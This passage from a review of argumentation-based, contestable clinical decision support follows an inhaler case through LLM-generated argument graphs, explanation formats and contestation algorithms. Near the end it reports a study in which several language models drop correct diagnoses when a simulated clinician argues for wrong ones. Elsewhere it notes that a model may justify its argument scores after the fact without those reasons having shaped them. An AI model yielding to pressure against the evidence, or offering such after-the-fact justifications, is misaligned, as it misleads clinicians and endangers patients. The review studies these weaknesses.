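More recent projects use language models to turn guidelines into rules instead of arguments. *MedGuideX* (2026) represents each recommendation as a decision tree with tests such as "age at least 65", so a person can check how it reached an answer. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), a language model converts guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence into logical rules. It then translates a patient's description into facts, and a solver computes the recommendations, each of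 which can be traced to individual rules. As in ArgEval, the language model interprets the text and the solver derives the conclusions, but the solver can't detect errors in the model's interpretation.

### Inventions, lost conditions and missing replies

A language model can go wrong in at least three ways when it writes arguments. The obvious safeguard is to link each argument to the passage it came from, but the link doesn't help equally with all three:

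| Mistake | Example for the inhaler | What a link to the source would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Invented argument | "Beta-agonists protect the heart in mild COPD" | There is no passage, or the passage doesn't support the claim |
| Lost condition | "Long-acting drugs are preferable", without "unless breathlessness is very occasional" | The missing words, if someone compares the two |
| Missing reply | Nothing about the rhythm warning concerning high doses | Nothing, because there is no argument to link |

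Models invent arguments because they produce text that fits the request. If the prompt asks for reasons against a treatment, the model will tend to supply some even if the guideline contains none. ArgMed-Agents is especially prone to this because its arguments come from what the model learned in training, and there is no passage to check them against. ArgEval gives the model the relevant passages, which should reduce the problem. But it records which passages mention each treatment, not which passage supports each argument, so a doctor who doubts an argument about surgery may have to search everything the guidelines say about surgery.

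Conditions can get lost because ArgEval rewrites them several times. The model may drop a qualification when it turns a passage into an argument, or change the meaning when it turns the plain-English condition into a formal test. The third argument in the table about surgery is meant for tumours that surgeons can't safely remove. Its formal test checks whether the tumour involves a critical structure or the patient is very unwell, so it would miss a tumour that was unsafe to remove for some other reason. Under the standard rules of the format used in the published code, a patient whose record omits both values also passes the test, so the argument against surgery applies to him by default. To catch such mistakes, a reviewer would need to see the passage, the argument and the formal test side by side.

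Missing replies are the hardest to notice. Some are missing because the model didn't generate them, and a verifier that uses the same model with a different prompt is likely to miss them too. Others are missing because the system doesn't allow them. Half of the versions of ArgEval allow only arguments directly for or against a treatment. For the man with COPD, such a version could include B, the argument about his heart's rhythm, but not C, the doctor's reply about high doses. The other versions allow one more level, so they could include C but not D, his wife's answer that he has new palpitations. The researchers stopped at two levels because more would take more computation and be harder for people to follow.

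A reviewer could catch some omissions by listing the guideline passages that no argument cites. If the guideline mentions high doses and nothing in the graph does, that passage will be on the list. This check finds only counterarguments that the guideline contains, so it misses those based on facts about an individual patient, such as his palpitations.

Villarroya-Martínez (2026), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence for the Retrieval, Processing and Generation of Knowledge*, proposes a system that would make each conclusion traceable to its sources. Villarroya-Martínez also points out that the field has no shared measures of argument quality. One team counts matched labels, another has a model grade the prose and a third counts exam answers, so nobody can tell whose arguments are best. None of these measures detects arguments that should have been included but were not.

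Language models have made arguments easier to write, but experts are still needed. An oncologist reviewed ArgEval's list of treatments and informed the rules behind its labels, and a clinical expert helped design its scheme. A hospital would still have to check several arguments for every treatment, along with their conditions and scores. Checking them is probably quicker than writing them, but it is easier to do badly, because a fluent argument looks complete even when it is missing a condition.

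## Producing an explanation from the arguments

A solver returns a list of accepted arguments or a column of scores, and few patients could understand either. The system has to select some of the arguments and present them in a form people can follow. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys the ways of doing this. Four suit the inhaler case: sentences built from templates, a tree of objections and answers, a ranking of the most influential arguments, and a dialogue.

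Suppose all four arguments are included and safety ranks above symptom relief. The solver accepts B (the patient should not have the beta-agonist, because it could disturb his heart's rhythm) and D (he has new palpitations). It rejects A (he should have the drug) and C (the rhythm warning concerns high doses).

### Sentences from templates

The simplest method attaches a sentence with blanks to each argumentation scheme. Castagna and colleagues define an explanation as such a sentence with its blanks filled in from an argument the solver has accepted. For the treatment scheme, the sentence might be "Given [facts], [treatment] should be considered, because it promotes [goal]." The program could print this for the beta-agonist when the solver accepted A, but now it can only print a sentence for B, such as "Given his heart disease, the beta-agonist could disturb his heart's rhythm, so he should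 not have it."

The program can't include a reason that the solver rejected, but it can leave out a lot. For example, that sentence doesn't show the doctor that his point about high doses was answered. CONSULT, the system for stroke patients, has templates for attacks as well as arguments. A program with such templates could add that the reassurance about doses isn't enough because of the palpitations.

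One argument may also need different wording for different readers. *PHAX* (İlgen, Dubey and Hattab, 2025) proposes a system that adjusts its explanations for patients, clinicians and policymakers, and it treats each change of wording as a claim that someone can dispute. The arguments for a simpler term are that lay readers meet it more often and that a language program detects no loss of meaning, while an argument against it is that it may be ambiguous in a clinic. The outcome can depend on the reader's role, so a patient might read "heart attack" where a cardiologist reads "myocardial infarction". Allowing the wording to be disputed is sensible because a simplified sentence can easily lose a condition. For example, "This inhaler is bad for your heart" is simpler than B but makes a different claim.

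### Objections and answers

A dispute tree shows how an argument survived. It starts with the argument to be explained, lists every argument that defeats it, and gives an answer to each. Here is the tree for B:

```
He should not have the beta-agonist, because it could disturb his heart's rhythm (B)
└─ Objection: the rhythm warning concerns high doses, not occasional use (C)
   └─ Answer: he has new palpitations that nobody has investigated (D)
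```

The doctor can now see why his point was defeated, and that he would have to dispute the palpitations to reinstate it. But the tree omits A, "he needs to breathe", which is probably the first thing the doctor would say. The tree is built only from defeats, and A attacks B without defeating it because safety ranks higher. The tree ought to list A as an objection and give the ranking as the answer. CONSULT's metalevel method, which turns preferences into arguments, would do this automatically.

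Ties are also awkward to explain. Without the ranking, A and B defeat each other, and A's only surviving defence against B is A itself. The tree would produce the explanation that he should have the drug, that he shouldn't, and that he should. A system would do better to report that the two arguments are tied and prompt the user to consider what would break the tie.

Trees also grow quickly. If every argument that needs defending faces three objections, two rounds of objections and answers add 24 entries below the first line. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes shorter forms, which show only a branch or path with the most relevant reasons, or only a set of arguments without spelling out the attacks. It also notes that dialogues, which may follow a dispute tree, can explain rejected arguments as well as accepted ones. The doctor might well prefer to start by asking why A failed.

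### The most influential arguments

When arguments have scores, a program can rank them by how much each one affects the result. One way to measure this is to remove an argument, run the solver again and record the difference. With the invented scores used earlier, the beta-agonist had a final strength of 0.58:

| Argument removed | Strength of A without it | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|
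| He fits the guideline's description | 0.23 | +0.35 |
| B: the drug could disturb his heart's rhythm | 0.85 | −0.27 |
| D: he has new palpitations | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| C: the warning concerns high doses | 0.55 | +0.03 |

This looks like the feature chart that was of little use to the wife at the start, but each row is a claim in the graph, so she can look up what it attacks and what attacks it. She could not do that if the screen showed only the numbers.

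These numbers can also understate an argument's importance. C's effect is only 0.03 because D has answered it, and it would rise to 0.15 if she withdrew the palpitations. The problem is worse with duplicated evidence. In the earlier example of ten papers about one trial, removing any single paper hardly changes the result, so a list of the most influential arguments would put all ten at the bottom, although the result depends on them together.

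Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, suggest such rankings for graphs that are too large to read, so that people need to check only the most significant parts. This is reasonable as long as the program first groups arguments that share a source.

### Asking EQRbot

Trees and rankings present everything at once, whereas in a dialogue people can ask for the part they want. Castagna and colleagues designed EQRbot to do this for CONSULT's patients, through the messaging service Telegram. Its name comes from the Explanation-Question-Response scheme, which combines an argument from expert opinion with an argument about what to do. If the solver had accepted the muscarinic antagonist in place of the beta-agonist, the scheme would look like this:

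| Part of the scheme | In the case of the inhaler |
|---|---|
| In the current state R | He has mild COPD, few symptoms and heart disease |
| acting on opinion α, from expert E in field F | giving a short-acting muscarinic antagonist, as the guideline advises for COPD |
| will result in a new state S | will open his airways |
| which will make proposition A true | which will make him less breathless |
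| and promote value v | and promote his wellbeing |

The "expert" here is a guideline. The scheme includes more than CONSULT's treatment scheme does, so it has ten critical questions instead of four. Several concern whether a better source exists, whether this one is trustworthy, and whether other experts agree. Another concerns whether the opinion is based on the facts of the current state. The wife can raise the palpitations under that question, which she could not do under the treatment scheme's four.

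In the worked example, Frida, who is pregnant, has a fever and headache from COVID-19, and the bot recommends paracetamol. She asks why it relies on that guideline, why that field of medicine is the relevant one, and whether there is an alternative. The bot produces each reply by filling in a template from an argument that the solver has accepted. In reply to the last question, it confirms that paracetamol is the most suitable drug because she is pregnant.

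Before Frida types anything, the solver has finished its work and the system has stored a fixed set of explanations. The bot asks for the context of her question and then for the question. It removes common words, reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, and returns the stored explanation that shares the most words with what she wrote. The bot uses no machine learning, and its word matching does not affect which arguments the solver accepts.

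If the wife types "he has been having palpitations", the bot can look for a stored explanation with similar words, but it can't add her report to the graph. If nothing fits, it gives a random response. The bot receives new data from the patient's record or sensors only when someone restarts the conversation. Castagna and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal rules of dialogue and may mishandle a question about something said earlier. EQRbot is therefore a good way to find out why the system gave its advice, but a poor way to challenge that advice.

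### A discussion among experts

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, by Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (November 2025), uses dialogue at an earlier stage, when the recommendation is still being made. Several experts, human or artificial, reach it together, and their explanations to one another become the record of why they chose it. The game's rules draw on fourteen publications about how medical specialists communicate, many of them about hospital meetings on cancer cases.

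One expert opens with the patient's history, a diagnosis, some advice and any concerns. The others can add to these or make one of three requests:

- *Explain*, when they accept a claim but want to know the reason for it.
- *Justify*, when they doubt it.
- *Clarify*, when they don't understand a term.

An expert who receives a request must deal with it before doing anything else, and one who can't justify a claim must retract it. Nobody can simply say "I disagree". In the inhaler case, a lung specialist might advise the beta-agonist and, when a cardiologist asks her to justify it, cite the patient's few symptoms. The cardiologist could then report the palpitations and suggest a heart tracing first, but would have to explain that suggestion if she asked.

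The program keeps a public list of what each expert has claimed and another of what they have agreed. When everyone consents to end the discussion, it treats every unchallenged claim as agreed, except claims that conflict. Shaheen and colleagues recognise the danger in this. In their example, three experts discuss a woman who may have an underactive thyroid. If the endocrinologist argues that one blood test is unnecessary but never questions the colleague who proposed it, the test stays on the agreed list. A junior nurse who keeps quiet could likewise be recorded as supporting a drug that she has doubts about.

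The agreed list records the claims these experts were willing to accept. It differs from an extension because no solver checks whether the claims can withstand their attackers. The patient and his wife don't take part, though a separate program could use the record to answer their questions afterwards.

### Evidence for several options

All of these forms can be used to defend a recommendation that the system has already made. Tim Miller argues for a different starting point in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). His proposal, Evaluative AI, shows the evidence for and against several options and leaves the judgement to the person. The worry behind it is that people who see a recommendation first either defer to it or dismiss it, without thinking much about the alternatives. For the man with COPD, the screen might look like this:

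| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Short-acting beta-agonist | He has few symptoms and no recent exacerbations | The warning about heart rhythm |
| Short-acting muscarinic antagonist | It works through a different mechanism, which the warning doesn't cover | It can cause a dry mouth |
| Long-acting bronchodilator | It is the usual preference unless breathlessness is very occasional | He may need relief only now and then |

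The doctor can also ask for the evidence on his own hypothesis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to images of skin, giving evidence for and against different cancer diagnoses. Miller doesn't want to abolish recommendations, which he allows may be the best way to make decisions at scale. Experiments with the new approach have so far had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that it made people's decisions more accurate, while *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement, and its participants paid only superficial attention to the evidence.

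Le and colleagues score the evidence by its "weight", which depends on how much more likely a finding would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. A morning cough would count in favour of COPD if it were three times as common in people with COPD as in people without it, but it would have no weight if it were equally common in both groups. This method works naturally for a diagnosis but is harder to apply to a treatment, since "he should have this inhaler" isn't a state of the world that makes a cough more or less likely.

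Yin and colleagues want to replace these weights with a scored graph of arguments. In Miller's version, each piece of evidence bears directly on an option, so the table above has no proper place for the doctor's reply about high doses. In the graph, evidence can also attack other evidence, and one hypothesis can support another. Their invented pneumonia example has symptoms at the bottom, diagnoses in the middle and treatments at the top. The program ranks the treatments and can identify the symptoms that matter most to each. For antiviral drugs, these are the high fever, the cough and a positive PCR test.

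A ranking brings back some of what Miller was trying to avoid, because a busy doctor may treat the top option as the recommendation, as the lung specialists using ROAD2H may have done. Yin and colleagues say the ranking expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision. However, theirs is a position paper that doesn't test the idea on anyone, so it is unclear whether people would compare the options or stop at the first.

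### What the explanation is faithful to

Whether an explanation is faithful to what produced the output depends on how the system works. Čyras and colleagues distinguish explanations of systems that already reason by argument from explanations added to some other kind of system afterwards. Language models complicate this, because the arguments can come from a model while a solver makes the decision. That leaves three arrangements:

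| Who or what supplies the arguments | What decides | What the arguments explain | If someone removes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write rules by hand | The solver | The calculation and the rules behind it | The solver recalculates |
| A language model writes and scores them | The solver | The calculation only | The solver recalculates |
| A program fits them to a finished prediction | A black-box model | Why the prediction might be reasonable | The prediction stays the same |

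ROAD2H and CONSULT use hand-written rules. If the system advises against the beta-agonist because of rules d2 and d3, those rules are the reason, and deleting one of them would change the advice. The explanation can still mislead by leaving out an objection, and EQRbot can return a true answer that doesn't address the user's question. A faithful explanation can also describe a bad rule, but a doctor who wants to know why d2 is there can look up the guideline or ask the person who encoded it.

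**Arguments from a language model.** Freedman and colleagues built Argumentative LLMs, a system in which a language model generates the arguments and a fixed formula computes the answer from the argument graph. They therefore call its explanations faithful, in contrast to step-by-step reasoning, where the steps a model prints may not be what led to its answer. Yin and colleagues say that explanations of this kind are faithful "by definition".

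Anyone can check how argument B's score of 0.6 contributes to the drug's final strength of 0.58. But the graph doesn't show why the model assigned 0.6, or why it wrote an argument about heart rhythm and none about tremor. If its training led it to score any argument against a beta-agonist highly, whatever the patient's condition, it could produce the same graph as a model whose scores followed the evidence. If the doctor asked it to justify the 0.6, it would probably give a sensible answer about observational studies. But it would write that answer afterward, and the studies may not have influenced the score.

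Freedman and colleagues concede that scoring an argument is "quite subjective", and they judge the scores by whether the final answers are right. A hospital could also alter a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the patient's name, and check whether the scores change. This might show that an irrelevant detail affects the scores, but it wouldn't reveal everything that does.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The wife can get B's score corrected, which will change the result, without knowing where the score came from. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's arguments about the next thousand patients needs to know much more.

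**Arguments fitted afterwards.** Shaheen and colleagues describe a method by Prakken and Ratsma that explains a classifier's output through a debate about past cases. One side cites a similar case from the training data with the same outcome. The other side cites a counterexample or points out differences. For the inhaler, the debate might open with a 67-year-old who had mild COPD and received the beta-agonist, and the wife might reply that this patient had a healthy heart. The explanation succeeds if the side defending the output can always win. The arguments give reasons for the output but are not presented as the classifier's own reasoning. Because the debate takes place after the classifier has produced its output, the wife could win every exchange without changing the recommendation.

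Reasons produced after the fact can be useful as long as readers don't mistake them for an account of how the answer was reached. *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for correct and incorrect medical diagnoses* (Molinet, Marro and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that generates explanations for trainee doctors from exam cases in which the right answer is already known. The program finds the patient's symptoms in the text, matches them to a medical database, and fills in a template listing which symptoms point to the correct diagnosis and which symptoms of the other diagnoses are missing. This suits a student who wants to know why the answer is right, but a care partner who wants to change the answer also needs to know how the machine reached it.

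### Whether clinical AI needs explanations

The effort to explain AI recommendations may be misplaced if what matters is whether the advice works. The ethicist Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019. He argues that doctors often don't know why a treatment works and rely on careful testing to show that it does, and that the same standard should apply to algorithms. If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain it, some patients will suffer avoidable harm.

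In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications from 25 journals over six years on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend towards one. They sorted the arguments into nine themes and paired them with rebuttals. London's view appears repeatedly as one pole of the debate. The other pole is Luciano Floridi's proposal to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice.

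Doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it stabilises mood, but one reply to London is that they know which facts about the patient led them to prescribe it. They can therefore hold back if the patient is very unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can make the same comparison with a black box, by checking the patient against a description of its training data. That seems right for age or ethnicity, but the check is less helpful for palpitations if the description doesn't mention them.

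Another reply is that test results may not carry over to a new clinic. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but in a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen treat this as a fault in the algorithm and its data, which openness about development could reveal. They add that a system can give a plausible explanation and still be wrong. Explaining each result would not have solved the hospital's problem, which required better lighting or a better model.

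Critics also dispute that hospitals must choose between accuracy and explanation. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports Cynthia Rudin's claim that an interpretable system could in principle replace any inexplicable one, and London's reply that interpretable models often take far longer to train. The evidence from argumentation is limited but mildly favors Rudin's view. Freedman and colleagues found that their system performed about as well as other ways of prompting the same models on claims, some of them adapted from medical exams. ArgEval's results against the plain models were more mixed.

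Explanations can also do harm. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) reports that clinicians seem less able to spot and correct a model's major errors when it emphasises explainability, perhaps because they become overconfident. It also notes that nobody holds doctors to the same standard of explainability, since many of their decisions rest on intuition. The risk of overconfidence should worry anyone who builds dispute trees, because a neat list of answered objections is likely to inspire confidence.

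Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the case against black boxes that act *on their own* is compelling but doesn't extend to every tool that lacks an explanation. Many of the arguments they read assume that a doctor who uses such a tool will use nothing else. Other authors think the need for an explanation depends on the decision. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a similar point about disputes over withdrawing treatment, which often arise because families don't know whether doctors think the treatment is useless or are rationing it. It also allows that greater accuracy might make up for the lack of transparency.

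London's argument is strongest where there is a right answer that someone can eventually check, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. But the choice of inhaler depends partly on how much risk the man would accept to breathe more easily. Good results in a trial would still be a strong reason to start from the system's recommendation. A plain list of the system's inputs would show his wife that it had no information about the palpitations, but she would need the graph of arguments to find out whether they ought to change the advice.

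## What a challenge changes

Someone has to turn an objection into an edit, such as a corrected fact, a new argument or a different score, before a solver can recalculate. The choice of edit determines how much the recommendation changes, and whether it changes for one patient or for all later patients too.

### Six things to dispute

| Target | Example for the inhaler | What the edit changes | Who is well placed to raise it |
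|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the patient | "He had palpitations after his last dose" | The record, and every argument that uses it | The patient, his wife, a nurse |
| Whether a rule applies | "The rhythm warning concerns high doses" | One inference, for this patient | A doctor or nurse |
| The rule itself | "Few symptoms shouldn't lead straight to a short-acting drug" | The shared knowledge base | A specialist, or whoever encoded the guideline |
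| A weight | "0.6 is too high for evidence like that" | One score | A doctor for the evidence, the patient for its importance to him |
| A preference | "I'd rather be a bit breathless than risk my heart" | A ranking, or a score for importance | The patient |
| A missing option | "Isn't there another kind of inhaler?" | The list of treatments to compare | Anyone, though a clinician has to judge whether it is suitable |

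*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 21 clinical, ethical and legal sources to describe what each person brings to a shared decision. The patient brings experience of the illness, goals, tolerance of risk and practical constraints. The clinician identifies suitable options and interprets the evidence. The last column mostly follows that division, but it would be a poor basis for access rights. For example, a patient's wife who has read the medicine's leaflet may be the first to ask whether a dose warning applies, and a doctor may spot a mistyped symptom score.

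Di Palma and colleagues also want people to be able to question the objective behind a result. Given the same clinical facts, a system prompted from an insurer's point of view may favour different outcomes from one prompted from the patient's. In an argument graph, the objective is visible in the reasons that support an option. If "it is the cheapest inhaler" supports the beta-agonist, the man can see that and ask whose goal it serves.

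### Palpitations after the last dose

Suppose the doctor prescribed the beta-agonist and the man has used it for a week. This example omits the earlier exchange about high doses to keep the arithmetic short, so A, the option of giving the drug, is back at 0.55. A has one supporter at 0.7 (the man fits the guideline's description) and one attacker, B, at 0.6 (the drug could disturb his heart's rhythm).

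His wife reports that he had palpitations after his last dose. This becomes E, a new attacker of A with a score of 0.5. The doctor answers that the palpitations began before he had the inhaler. This is F, which attacks E with a score of 0.6. The scoring rule is DF-QuAD, as before:

```
The wife adds E
  attack on A = 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.80
  A = 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.45

The doctor adds F
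  E = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20
  attack on A = 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68
  A = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.68) = 0.51
```

The doctor's answer brings A only part of the way back to 0.55, because F is not certain and E keeps a strength of 0.2. That seems right, since palpitations that began earlier could still have got worse on the drug.

The final score is just above 0.5, so a system that recommends anything above 0.5 would recommend the inhaler again. It takes very little to reverse this:

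| Argument | Score | A falls to 0.5 if the score is |
|---|---|---|
| He fits the guideline's description | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| B: the drug could disturb his heart's rhythm | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| E: he had palpitations after his last dose | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| F: they began before the inhaler | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Nobody can judge the evidence about beta-agonists finely enough to tell 0.6 from 0.625. The cut-off is no better supported than the scores. Freedman and colleagues use 0.5 to separate true claims from false ones in Argumentative LLMs, and say they neither validated nor tuned it. In the brain tumour study, scores from 0.25 to 0.75 all counted as "maybe recommended", which covers every result in this exchange. A screen that reported 0.55, 0.45 and 0.51 as "yes", "no" and "yes" would badly mislead the couple. It would be more accurate to tell them that the result is too close to call and show them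 what it depends on.

The doctor's answer also gives the wife another argument. If a man with heart disease had palpitations before he started the drug, someone should investigate them before he takes any more of it. Adding this as another attacker at only 0.3 lowers A to 0.46. At this point, the doctor and the wife would do better to arrange a heart tracing than to keep adjusting the graph.

### Working backwards from the answer

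The wife made an objection and then looked at the result. She could also start from a result and ask what would produce it. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) call this the contestability problem, which is to find the changes that would give an argument a desired strength.

The changes they consider are to link weights, which multiply an argument's strength before it counts, and not to base scores. A base score expresses how far someone believes an argument, and a link weight how relevant it is to the point at issue. The wife might accept that the palpitations began before the inhaler but say that this hardly matters, because they are worse now. She would then lower the weight on the link from F to E and leave F's score alone. (Yin, Potyka and Toni had studied the same question for base scores in 2024.)

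Their method works by trial and error:

1. Increase one link's weight by a tiny amount, recalculate, record how much the result moved, and put the weight back. Do this for every link.
2. Move all the weights a little in the direction that brings the result closer to the target, moving the most influential links furthest. Keep every weight between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat until the result is within 0.01 of the target, or stop after 1,000 rounds.

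Here is the first step for the inhaler, with every link starting at 1:

| Link | Change in A per unit of weight | A if someone cuts the link |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline description supports A | +0.35 | 0.16 |
| B attacks A | −0.24 | 0.75 |
| F attacks E | +0.06 | 0.45 |
| E attacks A | −0.04 | 0.55 |

The wife and the doctor have been arguing about the two links that matter least. Someone who wants to change the advice should first look at whether the man fits the guideline's description. The earlier doubt about how often he is breathless is relevant here.

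Yin and colleagues also prove what range of scores can be reached by changing link weights. The highest score here is 0.85, which comes from setting every support to 1 and every attack to 0. The lowest is 0.10, which comes from cutting the support for A, keeping both attacks on it and cutting F's attack on E. Every value in between is attainable. A score of 0.9 would require a new argument or a different base score.

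In tests on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, the algorithm always reached its target, in under 1.5 seconds on average, though it occasionally had to restart from different weights. The targets were halfway between the lowest and highest attainable values. The tests show that the search works, but no people took part, so they don't show whether anyone would find its answers helpful.

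One difficulty is that different changes to the links can usually produce the same result. To bring A down to 0.40, the program could lower the weight on the guideline link to 0.69, or it could cut F's link and lower the guideline link only to 0.86. The first change means that the man fits the description less well than everyone thought. The second also means that the doctor's reply is irrelevant. These are different medical claims, and the arithmetic gives no basis for choosing between them.

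The larger difficulty is that the method starts with the desired score and then finds weights that produce it. In Yin and colleagues' example, a film recommender gives a film 0.827 when the user thinks it deserves 0.3. The user is the authority on her own taste, so the program can reasonably adjust the weights until its score matches hers. But the wife's wish for a score of 0.40 is not evidence that the drug is unsafe. The method can show her where to look for a reason, and simply applying the new weights would amount to making one up.

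### One patient or every patient

Each of these edits concerns one man, so it is a local contestation. A global contestation changes the shared knowledge, which also changes the advice given to later patients. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* calls a method globally contestable if a challenge to one case can change how the method works and thereby improve its results on other cases. ArgEval, the system in that study, allows this because it uses one set of arguments for all patients. Users can edit the list of treatments, the arguments and their scores, and the definitions of the facts that the language model extracts from a case description.

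The researchers tried this on the 85-year-old with a tumour in the thalamus. The system had correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy (40 gray, the unit of radiation dose). But it ranked two unsuitable treatments, a longer course of 60 gray and surgery, above the drug temozolomide, which was a reasonable option. They made two corrections:

- **The longer course.** Four arguments supported it and two attacked it. The attackers rightly pointed out that the shorter course usually suits elderly patients better, but the supporters outweighed them. The researchers raised the attackers' scores and lowered the supporters' until the treatment scored slightly less than 0.5.
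- **Surgery.** The researchers rewrote the descriptions of two facts so that the model would recognise a tumour in the thalamus as unsafe to remove.

Two small corrections to one case raised the share of matching labels from 0.801 to 0.878 when all 360 test patients were run again, a gain of about 250 of the 3,240 labels. The ranking of treatments also improved. Overriding a recommendation could not have improved the results for other patients.

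The experiment shows that global correction is possible, but it is weak evidence of what a hospital would gain. The researchers made the edits themselves, knowing the right answers, and deliberately chose a moderately performing version of ArgEval, which left room for improvement. The corrected version matched only three more labels than the plain language model. The test patients were also unusually alike. Of the 360, 120 had a tumour in the thalamus, so one better description could improve the results for many of them. Because "not recommended" matched any score up to 0.5, lowering a treatment's score from just above 0.5 to just below it could turn a miss into a match with little change in the advice.

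The correction about the thalamus deserves more trust than the one about radiotherapy because it rests on a fact of anatomy that holds for every patient. For radiotherapy, the researchers solved the reverse problem by hand, choosing new scores because they gave the right answer for one man. Those scores might be wrong for a fit 70-year-old, and the overall match rate could rise even if they were.

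A global edit can also spread an error. Suppose the hospital hears about the palpitations and adds E to the shared graph as a reason against the beta-agonist for every COPD patient with heart disease. It leaves out the doctor's answer, because that was about when one man's palpitations began. Every later patient who otherwise resembles him now gets 0.45 instead of 0.55, because of palpitations the drug may not have caused. Their families could not easily find the mistake, since they know nothing about the case it came from.

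As a rough guide, challenges to facts and preferences should apply only to the patient they describe, while a challenge to a rule is worth little unless it applies globally. The scope of a challenge to a weight depends on whether the weight reflects the quality of the evidence, which is the same for everyone, or the importance of an outcome, which varies between patients. Before accepting a global edit, a hospital could rerun a few hundred old cases and read the ones where the advice changed. This would take little work and would have shown how many patients E affected, although someone would still have to notice that the new advice was wrong.

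### What is enough to overturn a decision

A program can recalculate after any edit, so a changed result doesn't show that the change was justified. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence would oblige decision makers, by their own standards, to reverse a decision. They argue that the usual explanations don't provide this evidence.

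Freiesleben and colleagues use examples mostly about loans and cheating in exams. They examine counterfactuals and two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's outputs for cases close to the one in question, and Anchors looks for conditions that are enough to keep the output the same. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a *larger* loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems wrong to her. They prove that, even if her intuition is correct, such a conflict shows only that the model's estimate is off for somebody with similar data. The estimate might still be right for her. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the conflict gives the bank no reason to reverse this particular decision.

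They think that three other kinds of evidence can be enough:

| Evidence | In the case of the inhaler |
|---|---|
| The data are wrong, and the correct data would change the decision | Someone typed a symptom score of 16 as 6 |
| The model left out something that would change the decision | The palpitations |
| Equally good models disagree about this person | Three of ten equally good models advise against the drug |

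In the last row, they would estimate at least a 30% chance that the decision is mistaken, if the data are right and nobody has a reason to prefer one model. A score of 0.51 raises a similar doubt, because equally defensible sets of scores fall on both sides of the threshold.

The negative result applies only partly to structured argumentation, because it is about methods that probe a black box from outside. If a solver makes the decision, the graph is the calculation itself, so a false premise in it is an error in this man's own case rather than in a similar one. But the graph doesn't contain the evidence that the premise is false. His wife had to report the palpitations, so the main claim, that an explanation alone is not enough, still holds. Leofante and colleagues had already listed grounds and explanations as separate requirements.

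The explanation still helps the person making a challenge more than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. They admit that a decision maker usually has no model that includes the new evidence, so the person affected has to argue for its effect, and the two sides negotiate. They recommend letting people try out different inputs, but that doesn't help if palpitations aren't an input. In an argument graph, the wife can see which part of the reasoning the palpitations affect and add them there. Somebody must still choose a score for them, which also takes negotiation, but over a much narrower question.

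They are sceptical of argument-based tools. They object that an earlier one, Algocate, needs a complete logical statement of the decision maker's norms and a ranking of how strong the arguments are. Writing this down does take work, as the slow encoding of the COPD guideline showed. But requiring a complete statement seems excessive, since the advantage of defeasible rules is that people can add exceptions later.

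Their account also deliberately leaves out ethical objections. It treats a decision as correct if it matches a hidden fact, such as whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. There is no such fact about how much risk a man should accept to breathe more easily. The account also doesn't help the applicant who lost her loan because she took parental leave. Her data may be correct and complete, and every model may agree about her, but she objects to the rule itself and needs to be told what it is before she can challenge it.

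### When a challenge should fail

Some challenges should not change the result, because if every challenge did, the result would depend only on who spoke last. An objection should have no effect if its facts are false, if someone has already answered it, if it repeats a reason already in the graph, or if it only expresses a wish for a different answer. The patient's wishes do count, and he can refuse the inhaler whatever its score. But if his wife keeps saying that she doesn't like it, that doesn't make the drug more dangerous.

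Some language models come close to this. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one experiment, the model chose a diagnosis and a simulated clinician then argued for a different one. Sometimes the clinician was right, and sometimes the clinician argued for a plausible but wrong alternative. The figures are the percentages of runs in which the model switched:

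| Model | Was wrong, switched to the right diagnosis | Was right, switched to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5 | 5.6–7.3 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9 | 6.6 |

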